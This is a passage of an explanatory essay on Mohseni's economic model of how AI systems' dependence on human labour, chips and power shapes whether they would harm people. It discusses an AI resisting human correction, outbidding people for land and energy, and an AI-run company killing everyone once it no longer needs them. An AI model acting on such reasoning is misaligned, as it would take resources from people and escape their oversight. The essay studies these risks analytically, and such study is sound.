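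Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues nearly the opposite. In Mohseni's account of his argument, an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. A farmer with a good tractor, for example, lacks a slave owner's reason to hold people captive. If people want only to live comfortably, satisfying them takes few resources, and an AI with limited goals would gain little by taking what they have.

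Mohseni accepts this for an AI that can get all it wants without touching anything people use. People would lose the benefits of trade but could go on living as they did before AI. He rejects it for an AI whose goals have no limit, because such an AI would always have a use for more land and energy. It could outbid people for both without attacking anyone. People may also want to be able to correct the AI, which gives it a reason to resist them even if its goals are modest.

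Companies that seek profit are closer to the AI with unlimited goals, because no amount of profit is enough. They have also had no reason to want most of the harm they have done. DuPont gained nothing from the illnesses of people who drank PFOA, but it didn't think preventing them was worth the price of an incinerator. A company that no longer needed people would have no motive to poison them, but it would have one less reason to buy the incinerator.

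Mohseni argues that somebody has to enforce the laws that others hope will protect people after AI has stopped needing them. If the enforcers are people, they need some way to impose losses on whoever breaks the law. In the worked example, once *θ* reaches 1, they would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of what the AI could produce. If the enforcers are AI systems, people are relying on how those systems treat them.

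Once trade and threats no longer work, people can rely only on the AI's concern for them. Mohseni represents this concern as the weight, between 0 and 1, that the AI puts on human wellbeing instead of its own goal. In the same example, if a unit of resources is worth 10 to the AI's goal, the AI must put a weight of at least 0.80 on human wellbeing before it will leave people the quarter they need. If a unit is worth 100, the weight must be at least 0.98. The figures depend on how we choose to measure the two goals. The required weight rises like this only if the AI keeps finding valuable uses for more resources as it becomes more capable, and Mohseni grants that it may not.

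The model also assumes, without showing, that *θ* will rise as AI improves. This is its most important premise, and it could be wrong, because people might keep finding new work that AI can't do. Mohseni recommends measuring how much AI depends on people as well as how capable it is. A system that can prove theorems still depends heavily on people if it can't do physical tasks such as changing a fuse.

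### Chips, power and repair

In November 2026 Mohseni named labour, chips and power as things that AI systems still need from people. One company, TSMC, makes most of the leading AI chips, largely in Taiwan. It prints the finest patterns with machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to build, each with more than 100,000 parts. Thousands of other companies supply the parts, chemicals and gases. The staff of all these companies need food, housing and schools for their children, so chipmaking also depends on many people outside the industry. Stross guessed that maintaining modern technology takes 100 million people, but nobody has counted.

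Chips also break. When Meta was training a large model on about 16,000 of them in 2024, hardware and software faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all of the interruptions by restarting the job, but it couldn't replace a dead chip. About 220 of the faults were in the chips or their memory. If all of these had been permanent and nobody had replaced anything, half the chips would have failed in a little over seven years at that rate.

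The electricity would fail much sooner. Gas and coal plants need regular deliveries or a working pipeline, and power lines need people to maintain them. In August 2003, some lines in Ohio sagged into trees that should have been cut back. A fault in the alarm software hid the problem from the control room, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Restoring it took thousands of engineers and line workers. Solar panels and batteries could keep a small data centre running for longer, until it needed a new part.

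For now, a company run entirely by AI would destroy itself if it killed everyone, and any AI capable of planning that could presumably work this out. This dependence on people is better protection than the finance director's fear of suffocating, because it doesn't rely on anyone's feelings or on who owns the company. But it does little for people outside the supply chain, and it can't stop an accident that nobody foresaw. It also weakens with each job that robots learn to do. It would end once robots could repair one another and run the mines, factories and power stations needed to make robots and chips, even if they still couldn't match people at everything.
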